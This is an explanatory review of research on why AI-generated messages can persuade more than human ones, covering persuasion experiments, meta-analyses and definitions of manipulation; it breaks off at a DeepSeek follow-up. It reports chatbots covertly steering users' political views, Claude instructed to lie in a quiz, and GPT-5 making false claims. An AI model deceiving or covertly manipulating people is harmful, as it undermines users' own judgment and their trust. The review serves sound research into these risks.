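# Why AI-Generated Messages Persuade Better Than Human Ones: Deliberate Manipulation, the Text Itself, or a Speaker Without Visible Motives

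## The three explanations and how experiments can tell them apart

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Further training, called post-training, teaches them to answer questions and follow instructions. In many recent experiments, text from language models changed people's opinions more than text written by people did. There are three possible explanations. The AI, or whoever instructs or trains it, may be pursuing a manipulative strategy. The text may have properties, such as its length or the number of facts in it, that would persuade no matter who wrote it. The audience may also lower its guard because it sees no human speaker with something to gain.

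### What a persuasion experiment measures

Most of the experiments follow the same pattern. In a study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers rated a political proposition from 0 to 100, read a paragraph, and then rated the proposition again. Each reader did this five times, with two paragraphs written by people, two written by AI, and one on an unrelated subject such as coral reefs or lighthouses.

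The off-topic paragraph is the control. People's answers change slightly between two ratings even when nobody has argued with them, and without a control a researcher would count that change as persuasion. More often, researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that meets no persuasion on the issue. In experiments with conversations, the control group usually has a conversation too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so that any effect of chatting itself would show up in both groups.

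Subtracting the control group's final score from that of the group that talked to a persuader gives the effect in percentage points. If people who talked to a persuader end at 58 on the 100-point scale and the control group ends at 50, the persuader's effect is 8 percentage points. The persuasive advantage of AI is the difference between the AI's effect and the human persuaders' effect in the same experiment. If an AI moves its persuadees (the people it is trying to persuade) by 12 points and human persuaders move theirs by 8, the AI's advantage is 4 points. Many of these experiments are preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This stops them from trying many comparisons afterwards and reporting only the one that worked.

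Some experiments record what people do, and some record what they intend to do. Others ask only how convincing a message seems, which can overstate how much it would persuade people.

### How large the advantage is

The meta-analysis *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI about as persuasive as people overall, though its definition of AI included robot journalists and many kinds of virtual assistants. The main reference for language models in particular is *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). Its literature search, which ran up to May 2025, found seven studies that directly compared a language model with human persuaders or human-written messages. Together they had 17,422 participants and made 12 separate comparisons.

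The pooled difference was g = 0.02. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual answers are, with a small correction for small samples. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, a g of 0.02 would be half a point. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so the data are consistent with a slight AI lead, a slight human lead or no difference.

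However, results varied considerably around this average, and about 76% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce. Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible explanations: which model the researchers used, whether it sent a single message or held a conversation, and what the topic was. None was statistically significant on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Format had the largest coefficient. Relative to humans, AI did about half a standard deviation worse with single messages than in conversations.

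That 82% is weaker evidence than it seems. The combined analysis estimates six quantities from only twelve results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. Also, every comparison with a GPT-3 model used single messages and every comparison with Claude used conversation, so the effect of a newer model is hard to separate from the effect of a conversation. The analysis even ranks the old GPT-3 models above GPT-4 once the other factors are held constant, which is probably a result of the same problem.

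A more recent meta-analysis of the same question offers only weak evidence that parity has ended. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a system of AI agents carry out the analysis, which found g = 0.14 across eight studies, with an interval that excludes zero. But the system could use any message that did not come from a language model as the comparison, and one of the eight studies measured which messages people preferred, not whether they changed their minds. Later conversational experiments are better evidence, and they do find AI ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues found it more persuasive than even champion debaters. An explanation therefore has to account for both the AI advantage in recent conversations and the parity in much of the earlier work.

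Nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to read or type text. The seven studies in the 2025 meta-analysis all recruited from online panels, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that earlier work dealt mainly with public policy and with samples from the US and UK. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. When it covertly argued against users' views of universal basic income for eight weeks, opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive chat. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations in the group meant to hear about it. This fits Simon's (2026) view, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that getting people's attention is the hard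 part. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, trusts the modest effects seen in the real world more than lab results, and guesses that AI persuasion, broadly understood, is between the level of the median person and that of the median professional.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the place of an aim

Whether AI persuades better by manipulating people depends on what counts as manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly, as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It also includes manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to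 damage the person's own decision-making. The paper treats deception as manipulation that plants a false belief. Simon uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for the rational kind alone.

These definitions depend on how a person's mind is changed, not on whether the result is good or bad. Honest diet advice can lead to an eating disorder, and a manipulated person may end up better off. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. A transcript from a persuasion experiment can contain the same mix, so a researcher who sorts messages into "manipulative" and "rational" will have to make judgments that another researcher might make differently.

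Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, come at the question from the side of the system. They describe manipulation along four dimensions:

- Incentives: the system has an incentive to influence people if doing so earns it more reward during training.
- Intent: it makes sense to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. This is a claim about patterns of behaviour, with no commitment to the system having a mind.
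- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off. One proposal is to compare them with how they would have been without it, but people change anyway, and which changes are bad is partly a question of values.

A system can have some of the four without the others. It may have an incentive that it never acts on, because it had too little data or training to discover the behaviour. It may also do something covert and harmful once, by accident, which is why Carroll and colleagues hesitate to leave intent out. Manipulation doesn't require falsehoods either. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend from boarding a plane can tell them true stories about recent crashes.

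Covertness is the most disputed of the four. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a requirement, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness only as a good proxy and warns that relying on it can backfire. The choice of definition affects how to interpret experiments. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy but invents half its statistics is manipulative by the standard of El-Sayed and colleagues, while a definition that requires a hidden objective might not count it.

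Deliberate manipulation is the useful concept for asking why AI persuades better. It means influence aimed at an outcome through deception, pressure or exploited weakness. The person being persuaded may or may not notice it, but someone or something must intend the outcome.

The intent to persuade may lie with the person who gives the instructions. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against each user's position whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The aim was entirely the researchers', and their control group used the same assistant without that instruction.

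The aim to persuade may also come from training. Developers can reward a model for replies that change minds, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere found that post-training could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Training can also make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it. Many chatbots learn from human raters who score their answers, and Carroll and colleagues point out that raters may approve of an authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong. A model trained on those scores could learn to use that tone. Models also learn from novels and internet text in which people manipulate one another, and can imitate that manipulation.

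The remaining possibility, and the hardest to establish, is that the model uses deception or pressure as a means to some end without being prompted to. Carroll and colleagues review tests of intent based on whether the system had other options, whether it could foresee the result, and whether the result served its objective. A related test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions stopped having that effect. Applying these tests usually requires some access to how the system represents the world, which is seldom available for language models. An experimenter can, however, remove the instruction and see whether the model still uses the tactic.

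AI sometimes persuades people without any intent behind it. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) recall the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish for the system to convince him of this. They therefore define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not the change is intended. Lemoine's case fits that definition, but calling it deliberate manipulation would also require evidence of intent.

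### What each explanation predicts

If a manipulative strategy produces the AI's advantage, then removing the manipulative tactics, or the instructions behind them, should shrink that advantage. But the aim of persuading can't explain the advantage by itself, because in most of these experiments the human persuaders are trying to change minds too. Hackenburg and colleagues offered theirs prizes of up to £1,000 for doing it well. For this explanation to hold, the AI would have to use manipulative tactics more often than the humans do, or more effectively.

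Which instruction the researchers remove also matters. "Give as many relevant facts as you can" is a persuasive strategy, and removing it may well make a model less convincing. But if the facts are true, the strategy is rational persuasion, so the result would be evidence that facts persuade, not that manipulation does. A better test would forbid lying or emotional pressure but let the model argue at the same length.

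The text explanation attributes the AI's advantage to features of the message that anyone can measure without knowing who wrote it or why. If this is right, the advantage should remain when readers don't know who the author is, and disappear when the AI and human messages are matched on those features. For instance, when Hackenburg and colleagues held their AI to human message length and writing speed, it only tied with the debaters they had coached.

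Equalising one feature tends to change others. A shorter reply also contains fewer factual claims, and a slower one gives the persuadee more time to counterargue, or think of objections. Researchers often try to separate such factors with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a measured intermediate variable. This is useful, but it cannot prove a cause by itself. If conversations with more factual claims also change more minds, the claims may be responsible, or some persuadees may be curious people who ask many questions, draw out more facts, and were already readier to change their minds.

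The speaker explanation draws on a theory from consumer research that predates language models. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders: what they are after, which tactics they use, and how to cope with them. *An Examination of Mediation* applies the model and says that people use this knowledge to judge a persuader's motives and intentions. For example, a follower who accepted a recommendation because the influencer was popular may start to examine its claims after learning that the influencer was paid. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, report that the model has continued to grow in importance.

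If this explanation applies to AI, a chatbot triggers less of the defence because it may seem, to the person typing, to earn no commission and have no career or party. The explanation depends on perceived persuasive intent, which is the audience's belief, correct or not, that the speaker wants to change their mind. Identical words should therefore persuade better under an AI label than under a human name.

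The words have to be identical because otherwise the text changes along with the motive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows the difficulty. Shoppers chose among five books and would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time by chance. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, they picked one 61% of the time. The figure was 55.5% when the chatbot's motive was disclosed, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and 41% when the chatbot had to conceal its motive. The fall to 41% probably happened because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose cannot push as hard, not because hiding a motive in itself makes a persuader weaker.

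The field experiment on basic income has the same problem. Participants rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn, but it still changed their views. The stealthy chatbot raised that suspicion by only 0.13 standard deviations and changed hardly anyone's views. So people can recognize a chatbot's intent and still change their minds, which counts against any strong version of the speaker explanation. But the open chat also included a median of 212 words on basic income, compared with 54 words per stealthy conversation in which the subject came up.

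Even when the words are identical, an authorship label can affect more than whether readers see a motive behind them. "Written by an AI" may suggest wide knowledge to one reader and unreliable facts to another, and these reactions could cancel out. A label experiment could then find no overall effect even if the label made some readers less guarded. Asking readers directly whether they thought the speaker wanted to change their mind helps separate the effect of perceived motive from these other reactions.

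More than one of these explanations can be true, because they concern different stages of the same event: somebody's aim shapes the text, the text has certain features, and a reader takes it in with some idea of who is speaking. An instruction to persuade may work because it produces replies full of facts, which a reader may mistake for neutral information. For the same reason, the contributions need not add up to 100%. In the earlier example, the AI moves people by 12 points and humans by 8. If long messages work only when the reader thinks a machine sent them, because so many facts from a person would feel like a hard sell, then shortening the AI's messages would remove the whole 4-point advantage, and so would putting a human name on the long ones. Two research teams could each make one of these changes and correctly report that it removed the entire advantage. Only an experiment that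 varied both length and label would show that the advantage depended on the two together.

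## Policy appeals read without knowing who wrote them

When readers don't know who wrote a message, any persuasive advantage has to come from the text. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three preregistered experiments of this kind with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. The first two compared AI messages with messages from ordinary people, one on banning smoking in public places and the other on banning assault weapons.

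For each policy, a language model wrote 50 messages and people recruited online wrote 50 more. The model was GPT-3 for smoking and GPT-3.5 for weapons, both early OpenAI models. The people and the model got the same instruction, to try their best to write a message of about 200 words (250 for weapons) that could persuade a reader. All the human writers already supported the policy, and the one with the most persuasive message would win $100.

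Readers rated the policy before and after reading one message, which for the control group was about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. Another group read AI messages that other people had picked as the most promising of five. These are the effects in percentage points:

| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Human | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| AI, picked by a person from five | 5.04 | 2.35 |

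In the third experiment, GPT-3.5 messages supporting a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration moved readers by about 3 points. The experiment had no human messages, so it can't show whether AI or human messages persuade better.

In the direct comparison, the AI was 0.26 points ahead on smoking and 0.52 points behind on weapons, and neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals extend to an AI lead of about 2 points on smoking but only 0.7 on weapons. Having a person pick from five AI messages added an estimated 0.94 points across the two experiments, just short of statistical significance.

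Bai and colleagues also asked readers in the weapons experiment who had probably written their message. About 94% of those with an AI message thought a human had written it, almost exactly the same share as among those with a human message. Because nearly everyone imagined a human speaker, the speaker explanation predicts a tie. But there would also be a tie if GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote no better than motivated amateurs, and the experiments can't separate these possibilities. The AI messages were no more persuasive even though they averaged 237 words and the human ones 200, which suggests that a little extra length isn't enough to give AI an advantage.

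### Facts and logic on one side, stories on the other

Readers thought people had written nearly all the messages, but they rated the AI and human authors differently. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI authors 3.6 points better informed, 3.5 points more logical and 7.3 points less angry. They rated the human authors 9.4 points higher for vivid storytelling and 3.9 points more unique, though the difference in uniqueness became marginal once Bai and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Readers saw no clear difference in how warm, moral, authentic or creative the authors were.

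Word counts are consistent with this. "I" and similar words made up 0.66% of the human messages and 0.01% of the AI ones, which suggests that people drew on their own experience and that the AI messages rarely included invented personal experience. The AI messages used "we" more often, while the human messages used "they" and negations more often. The AI messages averaged 83 on a software score for analytical language, compared with 59 for the human messages.

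Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that readers attributed the persuasiveness of the human appeals to narrative and personal experience, and that of the AI appeals to logic and clearly presented facts. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the readers rated the writers, and a mediation analysis then linked those ratings to changed opinions. In that analysis, perceived use of facts and evidence gave the AI an advantage of about 0.4 points, perceived logical reasoning about the same, and a perceived dispassionate voice about 0.3. Perceived uniqueness and originality gave the human writers advantages of 0.6 and 0.7 points.

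These figures can't simply be added up, because a reader who finds an author factual will often find the same author logical. Readers also gave their ratings after reading, so some may have called a message logical because it had already persuaded them.

If the two routes are real, AI and human messages tied because their different strengths happened to balance, and a change in either could break the tie. A model that kept its facts and learned to tell a good story should pull ahead, and so should people who had time to look up statistics. Equal averages can also hide differences in which readers each kind of message persuades. In an exploratory analysis, AI messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. A reader who started at 80 moved about 3 points further than one who started at 20. The human messages showed no such pattern. A campaign that wanted to win over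 opponents might therefore care which kind it used, even if the two tie on average.

Both models are now very old, and the human writers were amateurs. Bai and colleagues gave the smoking prompt to GPT-4 in November 2023, found that its language was much like GPT-3's, and concluded that their results would probably hold for newer models. But similar language is weak evidence of similar persuasiveness, especially since they also found that texts with quite different language can persuade equally well.

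### Text that feels easy to read

Readability formulas such as Flesch's, which estimate difficulty from the length of words and sentences, often rate AI text as harder to read than human text, so they don't support ease of reading as an explanation for AI's advantage. The AI messages in the policy experiments scored about one US school grade above the human ones. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people's arguments also scored as easier to read, though GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at a time.

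When participants in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* compared pairs of texts, they found the human one more readable only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one.

*Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better* reports four experiments comparing persuasive messages by GPT-4o with messages by lay writers. In the first two, the human messages were objectively easier to read, yet readers found the AI messages easier, more truthful and more likeable. The third experiment matched the two sets on objective reading ease, and the fourth also matched their arguments. Readers still rated the AI messages higher on all three.

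Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy or hard something is to take in. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains how fluency can make a claim seem true. To judge a claim, people consider whether it fits what they know, whether it is consistent, what evidence supports it, whether others accept it and whether its source is credible. They can work through the details or go by how easy the claim is to process. The shortcut is often sensible, since familiar and coherent material is easier to process. But people notice the ease without noticing its cause. For example, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise itself to be hard. Similarly, a reader might think an argument is sound because the prose is easy to read.

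The AI's lead did not vanish in the fourth experiment, where both sides made the same arguments. The lead therefore can't come only from GPT-4o picking the most typical arguments for a position, which feel easier and truer because readers have met them before. But two texts that make the same argument can still differ in order, transitions, tone, grammar and expressed certainty, and any of these could make one feel smoother. Matching the arguments also can't show which impression came first. Readers who liked a message for some other reason may have rated it generously on everything, including how easy it was to read.

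The preprint connects its results to the idea that people constantly predict the next words as they read, much as a language model does when it writes. AI text might then feel easy to read because it uses the words readers expect. This is only an interpretation of the results, but it is useful for the text explanation, which needs a measurable property of the text. Predictability is such a property, unlike the reader's feeling of ease.

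The effect of reading ease on belief is also in some doubt. Aktepe and Heck (2024), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, tried to replicate an experiment in which people judged statements truer when the print stood out from its background. Their participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. This counts against an effect of easy print more than against an effect of easy wording, which is what matters for AI text. Schwarz adds that fluency has more influence when people notice it change from one item to the next. An experiment that shows each reader both smooth and clumsy texts may therefore find a larger effect than a single leaflet would have on its reader.

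The four experiments measured how true and likeable the messages seemed, but not whether the smoother ones changed more minds.

### Larger models and single messages

If better writing made AI more persuasive, larger models should have an edge, because they generally write better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024, in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. Twenty-four models wrote 720 messages on ten policy issues. Twenty-two were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), all given the same short extra training in following instructions. The other two were the leading commercial models GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus. Participants read either one message of 150 to 250 words, written by a model or by human researchers, or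 no message, and then gave their opinion.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, as each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. In direct comparisons, a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the two commercial models. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

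In an exploratory analysis, a curve that flattens even faster fitted the data slightly better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. However, several curves fitted almost equally well, and on one, much larger models could gain as much as 5 points, so the forecast of a ceiling depends a good deal on which curve is right.

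Hackenburg and colleagues then investigated why the larger models were more persuasive. They scored the messages for length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored each model out of 3 on task completion, based on whether its messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion significantly predicted persuasiveness. Models that scored 2 or less hardly persuaded anyone. Once the researchers controlled for this score, the link between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

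The simplest reading is that small models fail because they ramble or argue for the wrong side, and that a model that writes coherently and stays on point has most of what a single short message needs. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus already had full marks on both counts, so they could not improve there. But as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, coherence may only correlate with something else that persuades.

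The lack of measured effects from length and readability also doesn't show that these don't matter. All the messages were meant to be about the same length, so the experiment could hardly show what a much longer text would do. And a readability formula doesn't capture how easy readers said GPT-4o's messages were to read.

The result applies to models without special training in persuasion, each sending one message without any information about the reader. A conversation gives a model more opportunities to persuade, including room for many more factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared chats with static 200-word messages and found the chats more persuasive. Participants stayed for an average of 7 turns and 9 minutes, though they could have left after 2 turns and still been paid.

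### Differences in wording, and whether they persuade

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) also compared human and AI versions of persuasive texts, using 196 features of grammar and vocabulary. The 1,500 human texts were passages from news articles, posts on X by diplomats and government authorities, and comments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Four models paraphrased each text, rewrote it to make the persuasion subtler or stronger, or wrote a new one from a one-sentence summary.

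The AI texts generally had more varied vocabulary, less repetition, and a higher share of content words, with fewer function words such as "the" and "of". Other differences depended on the instructions. When told to persuade more strongly, the models used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "more" and "best", and when told to be subtle they used "might" more often. Some of what looks like an AI style of persuasion may therefore be a response to the prompt. Modzelewski and colleagues did not try to separate the marks of persuasion from those of AI writing in general. Their annotators agreed that nearly all the sampled AI texts contained attempts to persuade, but the study did not measure anyone's opinions.

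AI writes in a similar style when nobody asks it to persuade. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Compared with essays written without AI, those that relied heavily on it had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. The team also had three newer models revise student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models added statistical and logical arguments, whereas people argued more from personal experience. This resembles what readers noticed in the policy messages. But the essays that relied heavily on AI were 69% more likely to take no side on whether money leads to happiness, so impersonal, analytical prose doesn't necessarily argue for anything.

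The same revisions contained more emotional language, with 37 to 54% more positive wording and 24 to 38% more negative wording. Bai and colleagues had found no significant difference in emotional tone, possibly because they used a single score for overall tone, in which positive and negative words can cancel out. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also found more emotional and moral language in AI donation appeals, but calls the reasons for their success speculative.

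Other findings contradict each other more directly. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) sums up earlier work in which AI relied more on logic and people more on expressions of support and trust. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, found nearly the reverse. They had three older models, including GPT-3.5, reply to posts from ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion for others to challenge and give an award to any comment that changes their mind. Almost all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase like the paper's title. The odds that an AI reply expressed support were more than six times those for award-winning human comments, while the odds that it conveyed knowledge were about half.

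The forum gives an award to comments that changed someone's mind. Human comments that won one had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that didn't, and 58% higher odds of appealing to something the writer and reader shared. The AI replies did less of both, so they should have been less persuasive, judging by what had worked for people on the forum.

Dönmez and Falenska showed paid online workers 100 pairs of replies, each containing a human comment that the original poster said had changed their view and a reply from GPT-3.5. The workers chose the AI reply as more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases, and it made little difference whether the human comment relied on knowledge or on trust. However, the workers were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the original posters never saw the AI replies.

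## Paid human persuaders against Claude in a quiz

A quiz measures persuasion directly, because the quiz taker either gives the answer the persuader wanted or doesn't. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran such a quiz in February 2025 with 1,242 Americans recruited online. Of those who took the quiz, 180 worked alone, about 350 chatted with a human persuader, and about 350 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other participants were the human persuaders.

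Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some tested general knowledge, such as whether Charles Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as "The Scream" and "The Ballet of the Swan" for a famous painting by Edvard Munch. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks' time. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They knew the right answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend, and had two to three minutes to chat about each question.

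Every participant earned £5. The 50 most persuasive humans, about one in seven, earned another £10. So did the most accurate quiz takers, which gave quiz takers a reason to resist bad advice. They knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help. Claude was allowed to lie and was instructed to write briefly and casually, with occasional typos.

The main measure was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was arguing for:

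| Persuader argued for | Claude | Human persuaders | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer (all questions) | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

All three leads were statistically significant. Because the direction of persuasion was random, a quiz taker who ignored the persuader would still have "complied" about half the time. The humans therefore raised compliance roughly 10 percentage points above chance, and Claude raised it about 17.5.

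Claude was more persuasive even when it argued for the right answer and had no need to deceive anyone, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from manipulation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from later experiments, in which GPT-5 and ordinary people argued for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. When the assigned answer was right, GPT-5 won agreement more often than the people did, even though it made false statements in about 5% of conversations and they did so in 35%.

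The quiz gives the speaker explanation little support either. About 91% of Claude's partners guessed afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, but so did 51% of those who had been talking to a person. People who took their human partner for an AI were no more compliant than those who didn't. Jones and colleagues made the same comparison and also found no difference. These tests are weak because people formed their guesses during the chat and weren't randomly assigned them, but if believing the speaker was an AI had a strong effect, compliance should have differed at least somewhat.

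### Skill at deceiving, or room to improve

Claude's lead over human persuaders was three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones, but this doesn't necessarily show a particular talent for deception. Human persuaders got 85% compliance when they argued for the right answer, so Claude could beat them by 15 points at most. When they argued for the wrong answer they got 35%, so Claude could lead by up to 65 points.

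Odds allow a fairer comparison. The odds of complying are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, and an odds ratio is how many times larger those odds are with one persuader than with another. If Claude multiplied the odds by 1.6 whatever it argued for, compliance would rise from 85% to about 90%, a gain of 5 points, and from 35% to about 46%, a gain of 11 points. These gains are close to Claude's actual leads.

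On the 42 questions that were neither very easy nor very hard, Schoenegger and colleagues estimated nearly equal odds ratios, 1.54 for right answers and 1.64 for wrong ones. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, so in both cases Claude roughly doubled the odds of the answer it was promoting. Human persuaders moved accuracy by only 7.8 points in either direction, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones.

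Leaving out the 12 easiest questions shrank Claude's lead on right answers from 3.5 to 2.7 points, which was no longer significant, while its lead on wrong answers stayed near 10. This doesn't fit the explanation so neatly, because removing easy questions should give a truthful persuader more room to improve answers and so widen the lead on right ones. An analysis of individual answers to the same questions did find a significant lead on right answers, so the result depends on the method.

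In the experiment with GPT-5, the AI or human adviser always disagreed with the participant on the last question, so advisers had about as much room to persuade with true claims as with false ones. GPT-5 won people over 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. Its lead was 13 points for true claims and 30 for false ones, although the difference between these leads could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be due more to people than to GPT-5, because people seem to find it hard to argue convincingly for something they don't believe. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer they had themselves rejected at the start, compared with 43% when they argued for a false answer they had originally given.

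### How much "absolutely" can explain

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders 14. Its messages scored at a US eighth-grade reading level, while the humans' scored between third and fourth grade. Claude used fewer hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", and fewer boosters, such as "very" and "really", which express a high but not extreme degree. It used more maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", which express the extreme.

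Schoenegger and colleagues used mediation analysis to see which of these features might account for Claude's lead. The method estimates how much having Claude instead of a human changes a feature (*a*), and how much compliance changes with that feature when the type of persuader is held constant (*b*). Multiplying *a* by *b* gives the part of the lead that the feature may account for.

For maximizers, *a* was 0.15, meaning that Claude used 0.15 more of them per 100 words than humans did. *b* was 10.4, meaning that one more maximizer per 100 words was associated with 10.4 points more compliance. The product is about 1.5 points. Claude's total lead in the models was roughly 8 points, so maximizers account for about a fifth of it. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 2.8 points, or about a tenth to a third of the lead.

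Claude wrote about 700 words over a whole quiz, so an *a* of 0.15 per 100 words comes to about one extra maximizer in ten conversations. A single "absolutely" is unlikely to have had such a large effect. Maximizers probably accompany something else that persuades, and Schoenegger and colleagues warn that maximizers may be a proxy for unmeasured features. They also caution that the analysis was exploratory and counted words without regard to how the persuader used them. The list had only eight words and left out "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the published sample chats.

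The direction of causation is also uncertain. Claude had instructions to adapt to its partner's tone. In one sample chat, the quiz taker replies to Claude's opening message with "Absolutely The Scream, yes". A persuader who matches that enthusiasm will use more maximizers with people who already agree, which would make the maximizers look persuasive in the statistics even if they had no effect.

If confidence is what persuades, other markers of confidence should also predict compliance, but neither hedges nor boosters did. This isn't decisive, because the word lists were crude. The boosters included "so", "right" and "well", which people mostly use for other purposes.

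Length may matter more than any of these. On its own, word count accounted for an estimated 6.5 points of Claude's lead, over four times as much as maximizers, but the estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from just below 0 to about 12. When Schoenegger and colleagues put word count, maximizers, boosters, hedges and emotional tone into one model, word count still had the largest estimate, at 4.8 points, but only the 1.4 points for maximizers were statistically significant. They conclude that length alone doesn't fully account for the advantage. That is fair, but the lack of significance isn't evidence that length has no effect. There is stronger evidence that maximizers contributed to Claude's lead than that length did, but length may have contributed much more.

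With all five features in the model, Claude's unexplained lead was only 1.7 points, which was not significant. The features together accounted for an estimated 6.2 points, but the uncertainty range included zero, so the estimate is too imprecise to show how much of the lead remains unexplained.

An experiment that varies confidence directly avoids many of these problems. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers to factual questions and AI comments on opinions. They kept the content the same but reworded it to sound hesitant, neutral or very sure ("undoubtedly"). They also varied how many facts, statistics and sources the answers contained. Detailed answers in a neutral tone went with the largest changes of belief. Very confident answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but made fewer of them switch sides, which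 is what a persuader in a two-answer quiz needs. The participants read single messages and knew that they came from an AI, so the result may not carry over to a chat. Still, it suggests that sounding more certain does not reliably persuade people. The later debate experiments also failed to confirm the certainty explanation, as Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximizers than its human rivals and still persuaded more.

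### DeepSeek's maximizers bring no overall lead

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 also fits poorly with the certainty explanation. In it, 559 new participants took the quiz alone or with DeepSeek, and questions on finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. There were no new human persuaders, so Schoenegger and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first quiz on the two kinds of question that both quizzes shared.

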